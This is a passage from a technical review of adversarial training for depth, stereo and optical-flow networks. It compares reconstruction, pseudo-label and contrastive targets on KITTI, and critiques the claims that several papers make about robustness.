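Here d* is the inverse depth divided by its mean over the image, and ∂ is the change from one pixel to the next. The penalty discourages jumps in depth, except where the image has an edge. Cheng and colleagues write their training objective with only the photometric error, but otherwise keep the original networks' training settings.

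One of those settings, the mask used by Godard and colleagues, might work against adversarial training. It leaves a pixel out of the loss if the rebuilt image matches the target no better there than the unshifted source does. This removes pixels that stand still in a video. However, an attack that pushes the depth estimate toward infinity brings the shift close to zero, so the rebuilt image becomes nearly the same as the unshifted source. The mask could then drop some of the most badly damaged pixels from training.

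### From meters to pixels

With f = 720 pixels and B = 0.54 m, the shift at depth D is 388.8/D pixels, so the correct shift for a car 10 m away is 38.9 pixels. The table shows how far the lookup lands from the right place when the network overestimates the distance. The distance errors are averages from Cheng and colleagues' tests on Monodepth2 with a tenth of the car's pixels altered, although those tests covered distances from 5 to 30 m.

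| Network | Depth error | Estimated depth | Shift | Lookup misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 6.08 m | 16.08 m | 24.2 pixels | 14.7 pixels |
| Hardened without a pasted car | 0.82 m | 10.82 m | 35.9 pixels | 2.9 pixels |
| Hardened with the full method | 0.25 m | 10.25 m | 37.9 pixels | about 1 pixel |

A miss of 14.7 pixels on a car 130 pixels wide visibly misplaces the license plate, lights and bumper edges, so the loss is high. A miss of one pixel changes the rebuilt image only along sharp edges, so training has much less left to correct once the depth error is down to about 0.25 m. In the actual runs, the misses are about a sixth smaller in pixels because the network receives KITTI's images at a reduced width of 1024 pixels.

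The same depth error also makes the lookup miss by fewer pixels when the object is farther away. If the network overestimates by 1 m, the lookup misses by 13 pixels for a car at 5 m, 3.5 pixels at 10 m and 0.4 pixels at 30 m. The loss responds more strongly to underestimates than to overestimates. For the car at 10 m, an estimate 6.08 m too short would miss by 60 pixels, while no overestimate can miss by more than 38.9 pixels.

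### Why a stable but wrong depth does not pay

The reconstruction loss penalizes a network that always outputs a depth of 20 m. For a car at 10 m, that output gives a shift of 19.4 pixels, but the correct shift is 38.9 pixels. A loss that only compared outputs with and without the pattern would give this network a perfect score. The two clean images contain the correct shift, and the attack cannot change them. The reconstruction loss is lowest when the estimate is both unaffected by the pattern and geometrically correct.

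This is why the attacked image goes into the network but not into the comparison. If the trainer compared the rebuilt image with the attacked target, the pattern would cause a mismatch at every depth, since the clean source doesn't contain it. The network could then lower its loss by predicting a wrong depth at which the source has a color close to the pattern's. Pasting the altered car into both views would also avoid this problem, and its strong colors would give plain surfaces some texture. But comparing clean images keeps the loss that the network originally learned from.

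Monodepth2's original training already separates the two roles in a milder form. Godard and colleagues randomly change the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the network's input images but compute the loss on the unchanged images, so the network learns that such changes don't affect depth. Cheng and colleagues in effect replace the random color change with a change that an attack chooses to do as much damage as possible.

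### Where the mismatch says little about depth

On a plain surface, the rebuilt image can match even if the depth is badly wrong. Suppose the car at 10 m has a uniform white panel 0.8 m wide, which covers 58 columns of the image. If the depth is off by 6.08 m, the lookup misses by 14.7 pixels. It still lands on the panel for about 43 of the 58 columns, so three quarters of the panel contributes nothing to the loss. But the panel's edge produces a mismatch, and the smoothness penalty favors giving the rest of the panel the same depth as its edge.

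Repeating patterns are worse, because they can have several good matches. If a fence at 10 m has slats that repeat every 12 pixels, a shift of 26.9 pixels matches just as well as the correct shift of 38.9 pixels. The wrong shift would put the fence at 14.5 m.

Even where only one depth gives the best match, training may not find it. The lookup blends neighboring pixels, so the gradient depends only on colors within about a pixel of the current position. If the estimate is 15 pixels off, the gradient may point away from the correct match. Watson, Firman and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Hints*, found such a case in Monodepth2's training images. For a pixel on a thin object, the loss was lower at the correct depth than at the network's estimate, but the network still predicted the wrong depth after 20 passes through the data.

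Their remedy, DepthHints, adds depth estimates from a classical stereo algorithm to the training. At each pixel, the training compares how well the network's depth and the algorithm's depth rebuild the image. Only where the algorithm's depth does better does the loss include an extra term that pulls the network toward it. Watson and colleagues report that the network used the hints at 85 percent of the available pixels at first and at 50 percent by the end. In hardening, the attack regularly moves the estimate many pixels away from the correct match, and a hint should help in that situation. However, the hardened DepthHints and Monodepth2 had nearly the same error, 0.27 and 0.25 m, when an attack altered a tenth of the car's pixels.

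Some parts of the target have no counterpart in the source. If the pasted car is 10 m away and the background is 30 m away, the car shifts by 38.9 pixels between the views and the background by only 13. A strip of background 26 pixels wide, directly to the left of the car, is therefore visible in the left image but hidden behind the car in the right one. At the correct depth, the lookup for this strip lands on the car and returns the wrong color. A depth of 10 m would return a piece of background instead, which may match better, so the loss can favor a depth map in which the car is too wide on its left side. Godard and colleagues reduce this problem by rebuilding the target from several source images and keeping the smallest error for each pixel. This doesn't help with a single stereo partner, because each pixel then has only one error. The attacked pixels are not affected, since the pasted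 car is in front of everything else in both views.

Reflections break the assumption that a point has the same color from both cameras. Godard and colleagues show that networks trained with their loss learn poor depth in reflective, distorted and color-saturated regions. This hardly matters for the pasted car, because both views show the same photograph, so any reflection in it has the same color in both. Reflections on a real car's glossy paint and windows move with the viewpoint. Cheng and colleagues leave a precise treatment of glare, reflections and shadows to future work.

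### Attacker and trainer pursue different quantities

The attacker minimizes the inverse depth while the trainer minimizes the photometric error, so the procedure is not strictly a min-max problem.

The usual argument for adversarial training assumes that the attack and the training step use the same loss. If the perturbation δ maximizes the training loss, then under suitable smoothness conditions a training step on the perturbed input also reduces the worst-case loss. This argument doesn't cover Cheng and colleagues' procedure, in which the two losses differ. Their attack may find a pattern that changes the predicted depth of a plain car panel from 10 m to 16 m with almost no effect on the photometric error, so the network learns little from it. Another pattern might increase the photometric error more by making the car look closer, but the attack never searches for it.

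There are still good reasons not to attack the photometric error directly. Once the lookup misses by more than the width of the local details, the colors don't differ much more as the miss grows, so the error levels off and gives the attack little direction, whereas the inverse depth keeps falling as the estimate moves farther away. An attacker on the road also wants the car to misjudge a distance and doesn't care how well the second view would be rebuilt. The procedure is best understood as training on damage from a realistic attacker, and the evidence for it is experimental.

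In *Improving Domain Generalization in Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation via Stabilized Adversarial Training*, Yao, Wu and colleagues used adversarial images to try to make depth networks work on unfamiliar scenes. They report that simply adding such images to self-supervised training can regularize the network too strongly and severely reduce its accuracy. They blame a conflict between two optimization goals and the sensitivity of U-Net-like depth networks, whose shortcut connections carry fine image detail directly to the output. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' hardened Monodepth2 lost very little clean accuracy, probably because they started from a finished network, used a low learning rate and attacked only the pasted car, so that most of each image trained the network much as before.

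### Which parts of the synthesis matter

Cheng and colleagues repeated the adversarial training of Monodepth2, changing one component at a time. The table gives the mean depth error on the car under two attacks, measured against each network's own output on the unattacked scene.

| Training images | A tenth of the car's pixels altered | All pixels altered by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.08 m | 11.68 m |
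| Full method | 0.25 m | 1.53 m |
| Without cars pasted over nearer objects | 0.25 m | 1.54 m |
| Car always seen straight on | 0.27 m | 1.66 m |
| No pasted car | 0.82 m | 2.17 m |

Widening the range of viewing angles from 10 to 40 degrees either way made little difference, with a gain of about 1 cm under the first attack and less under the second.

Distance mattered more. A distant car covers few pixels, and an error in its depth has little effect on the reconstruction loss because it barely shifts the pixel lookup. This weak signal probably contributes to the advantage of training at 5 to 10 m.

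Pasting sometimes produces physically impossible images, for example when a car at 10 m covers a real one at 6 m. Cheng and colleagues used a segmentation network to find such images and removed them from the training set. Robustness stayed the same, and clean error fell by about 1 percent. Impossible images are rare, so the result doesn't prove that the method would tolerate many of them.

They also tested a deliberate geometric error by pasting the car into the source as if the cameras were 0.27 m apart instead of 0.54 m. The resulting network blurred the car's outline, while the correctly trained one drew it sharply. Unfortunately, they show depth maps for this test but give no error figures, and the geometry implies a worse problem than blur. At half the baseline, a car at 10 m shifts by only 19.4 pixels. If the reconstruction still assumes 0.54 m, the depth that best rebuilds the car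 is 20 m, so training would push the network to double the distance. Three passes at a low learning rate may have been too few to move the estimate that far, especially with a gradient that depends on nearby pixels. The sharpness of an outline doesn't show whether the depth inside it is right, so anyone who uses the method with badly calibrated cameras should measure that depth.

Removing the pasted car has the largest effect. The attack then alters up to a tenth of the pixels of the street image itself, and the rest of the training stays the same. The error under the first attack rises from 0.25 to 0.82 m. This simpler training still achieves about 90 percent of the full method's reduction from 6.08 m, so the reconstruction loss produces most of the reduction even without synthesis.

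The remaining 0.57 m is hard to attribute to one cause. Without the pasted car, the network doesn't train on patterns concentrated on one object, or on a single pattern that has to work at many distances and angles. It also never trains on the test object, whereas the full method trains on the same black SUV that the attacks in the table alter. Part of the advantage of object synthesis may therefore come from training on this one photograph.

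## Other training targets for depth, compared

View reconstruction takes its training signal from a second image of the same scene. If there is no second image, or the network never learned from one, training needs another target. Cheng and colleagues knew of no earlier method for hardening depth networks, so they built the competing methods from other researchers' techniques for different tasks. These methods train on the same pasted car and the same kinds of attack, but differ in what the network has to match when it sees the attacked image.

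### Pseudo-labels and measured depth

Pseudo-labels replace measured depth with the original network's output on the clean scene. The loss is the mean squared difference between that output and what the network under training estimates from the attacked scene:

$$L_{pseudo}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\big(D_\theta(I')_i-D_{orig}(I)_i\big)^2$$

I is the clean scene, I′ the attacked one and n the number of pixels. Only the weights θ change during training.

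Suppose a car is 10 m away, the original network estimates 10.5 m, and the attack moves the estimate to 16.5 m. The squared error against the 10.5 m pseudo-label is then 36 m², and it falls to zero once the network estimates 10.5 m despite the attack pattern. Training can't remove the remaining half-meter error because it is in the pseudo-label itself. But pseudo-labels need neither LiDAR nor a second camera. Cheng and colleagues expected them to be a strong competitor because Petrovai and Nedevschi had found that they worked at least as well as measured depth in ordinary depth training.

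The measured-depth version replaces the pseudo-label with the true depth. However, the LiDAR measured the street behind the pasted car, so training on the raw measurements would teach the network to predict the street's depth where the car appears. The correct depth of the flat board follows from the pasting equations, but Cheng and colleagues don't specify which values they used for those pixels.

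### Matching features instead of depths

A depth network consists of an encoder, which turns the image into features (lists of numbers that describe its content), and a decoder, which turns the features into a depth map. Contrastive learning trains the encoder, usually to produce similar features for two versions of one image and dissimilar features for different images. Without the second goal, the encoder could meet the first perfectly by producing the same features for every image.

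Cheng and colleagues use SimSiam, a method by Chen and He that works without pushing different images apart. The clean scene and the attacked scene form a pair, and the trainer randomly changes the colors of both. Resizing or rotating them would also change the correct depth map, so Cheng and colleagues avoid it. The loss is

$$L_{con}=-\cos\big(h(f(I')),\,f(I)\big)$$

where f is the encoder and h is a small extra network that tries to predict the clean features from the attacked ones. Each training step treats f(I) as a constant. In SimSiam, this asymmetry keeps the encoder from giving every image the same features.

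The contrastive loss doesn't include depth, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why clean accuracy suffered. The clean error of Monodepth2 rose from 2.13 to 3.22 m, while reconstruction and pseudo-labels left it at 2.16 m. The decoder is probably part of the problem, because it was trained on the original encoder's features and the contrastive loss doesn't keep the new features close to them. The clean and attacked images can end up with the same features, and the decoder can still predict the wrong depth for both.

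### Results with a tenth of the car's pixels altered

The table compares the targets under an attack that changes up to a tenth of the car's pixels by any amount. It gives the mean depth error and the share of pixels whose depth stays within a factor of 1.25, both relative to the same network's output on the unattacked scene.

| Training target | Monodepth2: error | Monodepth2: within 1.25 | DepthHints: error | DepthHints: within 1.25 |
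|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 6.08 m | 51 percent | 3.19 m | 59 percent |
| View reconstruction | 0.25 m | 98 percent | 0.27 m | 99 percent |
| Measured depth | 0.75 m | 92 percent | not tested | not tested |
| Pseudo-label | 0.94 m | 93 percent | 0.48 m | 95 percent |
| Contrastive loss | 1.75 m | 54 percent | 1.56 m | 77 percent |

Reconstruction is clearly best on both networks, but pseudo-labels also remove about 85 percent of the original error. On Monodepth2, contrastive training cut the mean error in meters by 71 percent but barely changed the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25. It seems to have removed the very large errors but left substantial ones in nearly half the pixels.

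Measured depth and pseudo-labels are hard to rank as training targets. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, measured depth gave a lower mean error under all four attacks, but also fewer pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Under PGD with a limit of 0.2, for example, measured depth gave an error of 5.11 m with 32 percent of pixels within that factor, compared with 6.14 m and 50 percent for pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels therefore left fewer bad pixels, but those were further off. Cheng and colleagues call the two targets similar and conclude that the lack of measured depth isn't the bottleneck.

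Their paper's introduction compares the 0.25 m with an error of 1.18 m for "the supervised learning baseline", a pseudo-label network trained on PGD attacks, which alter all of the car's pixels slightly. The pseudo-label network trained on the same kind of attack as the reconstruction network had an error of 0.94 m. That is a little under four times the reconstruction network's error, instead of nearly five times.

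The ranking was the same indoors, where Cheng and colleagues attacked a square in the middle of each scene. With a tenth of the pixels altered, the original Monodepth2 had an error of 3.87 m, compared with 0.16 m after reconstruction training, 0.49 m after pseudo-label training and 1.12 m after contrastive training.

### When hardening makes a network more fragile

In Cheng and colleagues' results, the contrastive networks trained on area-limited attacks do not resist every kind of attack better than the original networks, although they write that all the hardened models do. The table gives the contrastive networks' errors under other kinds of attack.

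| Attack | Monodepth2: original | Monodepth2: contrastive | DepthHints: original | DepthHints: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 0.05 | 4.74 m | 6.61 m | 3.11 m | 4.05 m |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 11.68 m | 12.74 m | 6.44 m | 7.59 m |
| PGD, limit 0.2 | 17.10 m | 20.14 m | 18.37 m | 13.59 m |
| Patch on a tenth of the car | 2.71 m | 6.40 m | 0.70 m | 6.90 m |

The contrastive network is worse in seven of the eight comparisons. DepthHints was nearly immune to the patch before this training and had ten times the error afterwards. One possible reason is that SimSiam compares a single feature vector per image. If the adapted version does the same, a patch that corrupts the features of one small region hardly changes the average over the whole image, so the loss does little to train the encoder to correct them.

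Contrastive training on PGD attacks avoided this failure and beat the original networks under all eight attacks in the main comparison. It also beat reconstruction training on PGD in 6 of 16 cases, although Cheng and colleagues write that reconstruction wins regardless of the training attack. The largest gap was on DepthHints under PGD with a limit of 0.2, where the error was 2.60 m for contrastive training and 6.14 m for reconstruction training. But the contrastive DepthHints had an error of 3.93 m on clean images, nearly twice the original's 2.02 m, so its estimates were stable under attack but not accurate.

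### Adding the losses together

The three losses affect the network differently, so a trainer can also add them together. Cheng and colleagues did this for Monodepth2, using area-limited attacks in training. The table gives the errors under attack in meters, with reconstruction alone for comparison.

| Attack | Reconstruction | + contrastive | + pseudo-label | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 of the car's pixels | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
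| 1/10 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 1/5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 1/3 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| PGD, limit 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.59 | 1.64 |
| PGD, limit 0.2 | 3.46 | 3.38 | 3.55 | 3.06 |
| Patch | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Combining all three losses gave the lowest error under five of the eight attacks, although the lead was less than a centimeter when the attack changed a tenth of the pixels. In the conference version, Cheng and colleagues claimed an improvement "under some attacks", which fits these numbers better than the unqualified claim in the 2024 version. Adding only the contrastive loss helped against PGD but nearly doubled the error under the patch attack.

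Most of these differences are small, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. Leaving out reconstruction has a much larger effect. With only the contrastive loss and pseudo-labels, the error at a tenth of the pixels was 0.85 m. Reconstruction also removes most of the contrastive loss's damage to clean accuracy, since training with both gave a clean error of 2.17 m. This supports the suspicion about the decoder, because the reconstruction loss forces the new features to produce a correct depth map.

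### Why reconstruction might beat measured depth

Surprisingly, an indirect signal such as color mismatch trains a network better than the depth itself. According to Cheng and colleagues, this is because reconstruction continues the procedure that the network's designers developed and tested.

This explanation accounts for the results with measured depth better than those with pseudo-labels. The original network has already minimized the reconstruction loss on clean images, while measured depth introduces a new loss that changes the weights even without an attack. But the original network also matches its own pseudo-labels perfectly on clean images, and pseudo-labels still did worse than reconstruction.

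DepthHints provides another test, because its original training already included a term that pulls depth toward a stereo algorithm's estimates. If familiarity matters, pseudo-labels should suit DepthHints better than Monodepth2, but the evidence is mixed. With a tenth of the pixels altered, the pseudo-label error was 1.8 times the reconstruction error on DepthHints and 3.8 times on Monodepth2, as expected. Under PGD with a limit of 0.1, the ratio was higher on DepthHints (1.9) than on Monodepth2 (1.7).

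Training on measured depth instead of pseudo-labels closed only 9 to 49 percent of the gap to reconstruction, depending on the attack, so errors in the pseudo-labels are not the main problem either.

How the loss changes with distance could matter as much as its familiarity. If the network overestimates depth by 10 percent, the squared error is 1 m² at 10 m and 36 m² at 60 m. In reconstruction, the same 10 percent error shifts the lookup by fewer pixels the farther away the surface is. Reconstruction therefore emphasizes near surfaces, such as the attacked car, which is only 5 to 10 m away during training, while squared depth error emphasizes distant ones.

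With measured depth as the target, the car may contribute little to the training loss. The original Monodepth2 has a root-mean-square error of 4.63 m on clean images, or a mean squared error of about 21 m². A car 7.5 m away covers about a twentieth of the image, so a 6 m error on it adds only about 2 m² to the average. By this rough estimate, about nine tenths of the loss at the start of hardening would come from ordinary errors on the rest of the street. This can't explain why pseudo-labels also do worse than reconstruction, because with them the street starts with almost no error. The cause there may be that the gradient of the squared error shrinks as the error does. At an error of 0.94 m, each pixel's contribution to the gradient is only 15 percent of what it was at 6.08 m.

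To confirm the familiarity explanation, someone would have to train two copies of one architecture, one by reconstruction and the other on measured depth, then adversarially train each copy with each target separately. If Cheng and colleagues are right, each copy should do best with the target used in its original training. The measured-depth runs should use the board's exact depth for the car and try an absolute or inverse-depth error alongside the squared one. Each target also needs its own learning rate, because the rate in the original comparison came from reconstruction training. The test should compare the estimates with the known distance of the pasted car as well as with the network's clean output.

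### Targets in later work

Newer work on robust depth has returned to the choice between measured depth and pseudo-labels, mostly for bad weather and darkness. *OpenDepth* (2026) adapts a pretrained image-editing model to depth estimation and trains it on degraded images. Two otherwise identical versions were trained to match either the true depth or the network's own prediction for the clean image. Training on true depth gave better results on all four benchmarks for adverse conditions, raising the δ < 1.25 accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. *OpenDepth* attributes this to the network's poor clean-image predictions at night, since training on them builds in their errors. Better labels helped Cheng and colleagues' networks less, possibly because those networks had already learned from the same KITTI streets used for hardening. No attacker chose the degradations in *OpenDepth*, so the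 result may not carry over to adversarial training.

A better teacher could also improve the pseudo-labels. *Always Clear Depth* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains a network for bad weather on the outputs of a teacher network and of Depth Anything V2, a large pretrained depth estimator. Part of the loss uses the ranking of depths, which doesn't depend on the teacher's scale. In that paper, "adversarial training" has a different meaning: a technique that makes the synthetic weather images look natural. Hardening could use a similar teacher, for instance by replacing Monodepth2's own estimates with those of a stronger network.

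Since many current depth estimators start from the same pretrained encoder, one hardened encoder could in principle protect several of them. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, tested this idea on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They hardened the encoder with a method called DeACL, whose loss is

$$L=d\big(f_R(x),f(x)\big)+2\,d\big(f_R(x'),f_R(x)\big)$$

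where f is the original encoder, f_R the hardened one, x′ the attacked image and d a distance that shrinks as the cosine similarity grows. The second term resembles Cheng and colleagues' contrastive loss. The first keeps the clean features close to the original ones, which the contrastive loss doesn't do.

Kowalczuk and colleagues then trained a linear depth head on the frozen features and attacked the resulting model on indoor images with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. They optimized one attack to change the features as much as possible and the other to increase the depth error directly. The table gives the root-mean-square errors.

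| Encoder | Clean images | Attack on the features | Attack on the depth output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINO | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Hardened with DeACL | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

Hardening the encoder helped against the attack on the features but did almost nothing against the attack on the depth output, probably because similar features don't guarantee similar depth. Two feature vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 can still differ by 14 percent of their length, and a depth head that is very sensitive to changes in that direction will turn the difference into a large error. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the weak result to the training data. They hardened the encoder on ImageNet photographs, and in classification the only clear gain against direct attacks was on a dataset drawn from ImageNet. By that reasoning, an encoder for driving should be trained on driving scenes.

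*Dithering Defense* argues that adversarial training is incompatible with frozen encoders and alters the input image instead. Reducing each color channel to three levels and spreading the rounding errors over neighboring pixels lowered a DINOv2 depth estimator's error under PGD from 6.41 to 0.64, while raising its error on clean images from 0.55 to 0.59. The PGD results are for an attacker who doesn't account for the dithering.

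A trainer can harden an encoder and still keep it interchangeable with the original, so the claim of incompatibility is too strong. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its loss pulls the features of patched images toward the original encoder's features for the clean images, and holds the clean features in place. The hardened encoder then replaces the original, and the rest of the model needs no retraining. *LORE* (2025) constrains training to keep the encoder close to the original, with an adjustable setting for how much clean quality to give up. It mainly concerns CLIP, an encoder that links images and text, but also covers DINOv2.

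Both methods use a kind of pseudo-label for features, so the result on DINO is a reason for caution about applying them to depth. A safer design would run the training attack through the depth head, as Cheng and colleagues do, and add the original network's depth map as a second target. Training would then include the small feature changes that cause large depth errors.

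## Adversarial fine-tuning of flow and stereo networks

Stereo and flow networks avoid the label problem that complicates hardening depth networks. The 2012 and 2015 editions of KITTI each include measured disparity and flow for about 200 image pairs. These labels stay correct when every pixel value changes by a few brightness levels, because nothing in the scene moves. But 200 pairs are too few to train a network from scratch, so researchers fine-tune a pretrained network on a mixture of clean and attacked pairs.

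Wong and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned stereo networks, and Schrodi and colleagues did the same for flow networks. Both groups fine-tuned a separate copy of each network for each of four L-infinity limits (0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02). They computed the training attacks and tested the results differently.

| | Wong and colleagues | Schrodi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | PSMNet, DeepPruner, AANet | RAFT, PWC-Net, Robust FlowNetC |
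| Training pairs | 160 from KITTI 2015 | 194 from KITTI 2012 |
| Training attack | FGSM, computed once against the original network | I-FGSM, computed at every training step against the current network |
| Length of training | 150 passes through the data | 30,000 steps, about 155 passes |
| Control trained on clean images only | yes | none reported |
| Attacks in the tests | FGSM, old and recomputed | I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, recomputed |

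### Stereo: attacks computed before training

Wong and colleagues first tried a simpler defense, blurring the images slightly before passing them to the network. Blurring increased the error on both attacked and clean images, so they turned to fine-tuning.

For each training pair, Wong and colleagues computed one FGSM perturbation for the left image and another for the right, using the network's training loss and the disparity measured by LiDAR. They then trained on the 160 clean pairs together with their 160 perturbed versions, with a learning rate of 0.001 for PSMNet and 0.0001 for the other two networks.

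Wong and colleagues call this adversarial data augmentation. It is not quite adversarial training, because the perturbations target the original network and stay the same while the weights change.

As a control, they also fine-tuned each network on clean images alone. They had shrunk the images from 376 × 1240 to 256 × 640 pixels to save computing power, which slightly raised the error of the published networks. Further training at the smaller size might lower the error even without attacked images.

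### Old and recomputed attacks

Wong and colleagues tested the fine-tuned networks on the perturbations they had already computed against the original networks and on new ones computed against the fine-tuned networks.

Training on a fixed perturbation can leave a network vulnerable to a recomputed one. For example, a toy network has two inputs and the output 3x₁ − x₂. If each input can change by at most 0.02, the most harmful perturbation adds 0.02 to x₁ and subtracts 0.02 from x₂, which raises the output by 0.08. Training on this one perturbation could change the network's output to x₁ + x₂. The old perturbation then has no effect, and the clean output is unchanged wherever x₁ = x₂. But an attacker who recomputes the perturbation can add 0.02 to both inputs and still raise the output by 0.04.

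The table gives the share of wrong pixels on KITTI 2015 under FGSM with a limit of 0.02.

| Network | Old attack | Recomputed attack |
|---|---|---|
| PSMNet, original | 97.33 percent | – |
| PSMNet, fine-tuned at 0.02 | 2.74 percent | 13.84 percent |
| PSMNet, fine-tuned at 0.002 | 27.03 percent | 23.74 percent |
| DeepPruner, original | 59.86 percent | – |
| DeepPruner, fine-tuned at 0.02 | 3.33 percent | 21.39 percent |
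| DeepPruner, fine-tuned at 0.002 | 17.99 percent | 13.01 percent |

After fine-tuning at 0.02, PSMNet had a lower error against the old attack than the original network had on clean images, which was 3.27 percent. Against the recomputed attack, its error was five times as high. Wong and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the brightness patterns of the large perturbations. The network may also have learned to exploit the perturbations, since FGSM computes each one from the true disparity and its pattern therefore carries some information about the right answer.

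The networks fine-tuned at 0.002 did better against the recomputed attack than against the old one. This shows that the recomputed attack was weaker than it could have been, though Wong and colleagues count the result in favor of training on small perturbations. An attacker who knows the fine-tuned network can always reuse the old perturbation, so the strongest new attack must do at least as much damage. FGSM evidently missed that attack, perhaps because it follows the gradient at the clean image for the whole distance of 0.02, even if the gradient changes direction well before the end. For these two networks, the old attack's figures of 27.03 and 17.99 percent are the better measure of robustness.

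In the table, training on larger perturbations made PSMNet more robust against new attacks but not DeepPruner, which had a lower error after fine-tuning at 0.002 (13.01 percent) than at 0.02 (21.39 percent). This also contradicts Wong and colleagues' statement that training on larger perturbations increases this robustness. They used only 40 pairs for validation, so small differences between networks don't mean much, though the gap for DeepPruner is fairly large.

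The most important gap is that Wong and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned networks only with FGSM, so the published results don't show how these networks would perform under the stronger 40-step attacks.

### Flow: attacks computed during training

Schrodi and colleagues used adversarial training in the full sense, recomputing the perturbations at every training step to target the current network. Robust FlowNetC is their enlarged version of FlowNetC. All three networks have a correlation layer, which scores how well points in one frame match points in the other.

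One training step went as follows:

1. The trainer takes one pair of frames at 256 × 640 pixels.
2. I-FGSM alters both frames to increase the squared flow error, in steps of 0.002 and within the chosen limit.
3. The network trains on a batch that contains the clean pair and the attacked pair.

Schrodi and colleagues chose the squared error because it did more damage than the absolute error or the cosine objective. They set the learning rate to 0.000125 for RAFT and 0.00001 for the other two, and used no other data augmentation, such as random crops or color changes.

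Schrodi and colleagues don't state which flow the networks had to match. They describe the 194 pairs as the KITTI 2012 "test" set, whose true flow KITTI keeps private. But KITTI 2012 has 194 pairs with measured flow, so "test" may be a mistake. The attack also suggests that they used measured flow. If they had used the original network's output as a pseudo-label, I-FGSM would have been stuck at the start of training, unless they added a random start that they don't mention.

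RAFT's clean error on KITTI 2015 rose even at the smallest limit, 0.002, and nearly doubled at 0.02. This is odd if the labels were measured flow, because the networks had never trained on KITTI, and 155 passes through KITTI 2012 should have improved their accuracy on the similar streets of KITTI 2015. The attacked pairs may have caused the increase, but so may overfitting to 194 pairs without data augmentation.

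Schrodi and colleagues report no control fine-tuned on clean pairs alone, and their plots contain only the four versions fine-tuned on attacks. The change in a flow network's clean error therefore combines the effect of the attacks with the effect of moving to a new dataset. The control was less important for stereo, because Wong and colleagues started from networks that had already trained on KITTI.

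### Robustness to I-FGSM and MI-FGSM

Schrodi and colleagues then attacked the fine-tuned networks with newly computed perturbations on KITTI 2015. They report that fine-tuning made all three networks more robust to I-FGSM, and that a larger perturbation limit during training made them more robust still. They show these results only as curves, which reach errors of about 40 pixels for RAFT and about 120 for PWC-Net. The highest errors presumably belong to networks trained on the smallest perturbations and tested on the largest.

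They also tested MI-FGSM, which the networks had not met in training. It replaces the current gradient with a running average:

$$m^{n+1}=\beta\,m^{n}+(1-\beta)\,\frac{g^{n+1}}{\|g^{n+1}\|_1}$$

Here g is the gradient at the current step. Each pixel value moves by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign of m. With β = 0.47, the latest gradient gets 53 percent of the weight, the one before it 25 percent, and all earlier ones together 22 percent. The averaging keeps the attack from reversing direction at every step.

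The fine-tuned networks also resisted MI-FGSM, which surprised Schrodi and colleagues because they regard it as the stronger attack. In Wong and colleagues' stereo tests, however, MI-FGSM was no stronger than I-FGSM. On KITTI 2012 with a limit of 0.02, I-FGSM made 100 percent of the pixels wrong in PSMNet and DeepPruner and 86 percent in AANet, while MI-FGSM reached 96, 98 and 66 percent. The two attacks also have the same starting point and limit, and they search in nearly the same direction. Robustness to MI-FGSM is therefore useful evidence that the networks hadn't simply adapted to one algorithm, but it is little evidence of robustness to other kinds of attack.

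On their conference poster, Schrodi and colleagues state that adversarial data augmentation can rectify the networks' weakness to perturbations. Their experiments support only the claim that it reduces this weakness, with the largest reduction where clean accuracy drops most.

### Does training on small perturbations protect against large ones?

Wong and colleagues recommend training at 0.002 because it left clean accuracy nearly unchanged and still protected the networks against attacks ten times as large. PSMNet's error under the recomputed attack at 0.02 fell from 97.33 to 23.74 percent. For flow networks, however, Schrodi and colleagues found that training at 0.002 gave no significant protection at 0.02, and they left the reason to future work.

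The training attacks probably don't explain the disagreement. I-FGSM would normally produce finer perturbations than FGSM, but Schrodi and colleagues used a step size of 0.002 for every limit. At a limit of 0.002, the first step already takes each pixel's perturbation to the edge of the allowed range, as FGSM does. Later steps can only move the perturbation between −0.002, 0 and +0.002.

The test attacks differ much more. FGSM takes one step, and the stereo results show that it can miss harmful perturbations on a fine-tuned network. I-FGSM takes several smaller steps and recomputes its direction at each one. A network that resists one large step but not a series of small ones would look robust in Wong and colleagues' test and fragile in Schrodi and colleagues' test. This is the most likely explanation, and if it is correct, the stereo results overstate how much protection fine-tuning gives.

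The tasks and the error measures may also contribute. Flow allows more wrong matches than stereo, because in stereo each point can only shift sideways. The stereo measure counts wrong pixels, so the error can fall from 97 to 24 percent even if the remaining wrong pixels are very far off. The flow measure averages the size of the errors, so a few very large ones can keep it high.

Attacking PSMNet with 40 steps of I-FGSM after fine-tuning it at 0.002 could settle much of this disagreement. If the error returned to nearly 100 percent, the disagreement would come from the attack. If it stayed near 24 percent, that would mean stereo networks gain more than flow networks do from fine-tuning on small perturbations.

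Wong and colleagues also suggested repeatedly computing small perturbations of various sizes during training. Schrodi and colleagues' procedure is similar, but each run used a single limit on perturbation size.

### Attacks that respect the geometry of two cameras

The perturbations in both experiments change the two images independently. A point on a car door may become brighter in the left image and darker in the right one, which no paint on the door could achieve. Cheng, Healey and Wu (2021), in *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching*, therefore tied the two changes together. Their attack optimizes one perturbation map P for the right image and shifts it by the true disparity D for the left:

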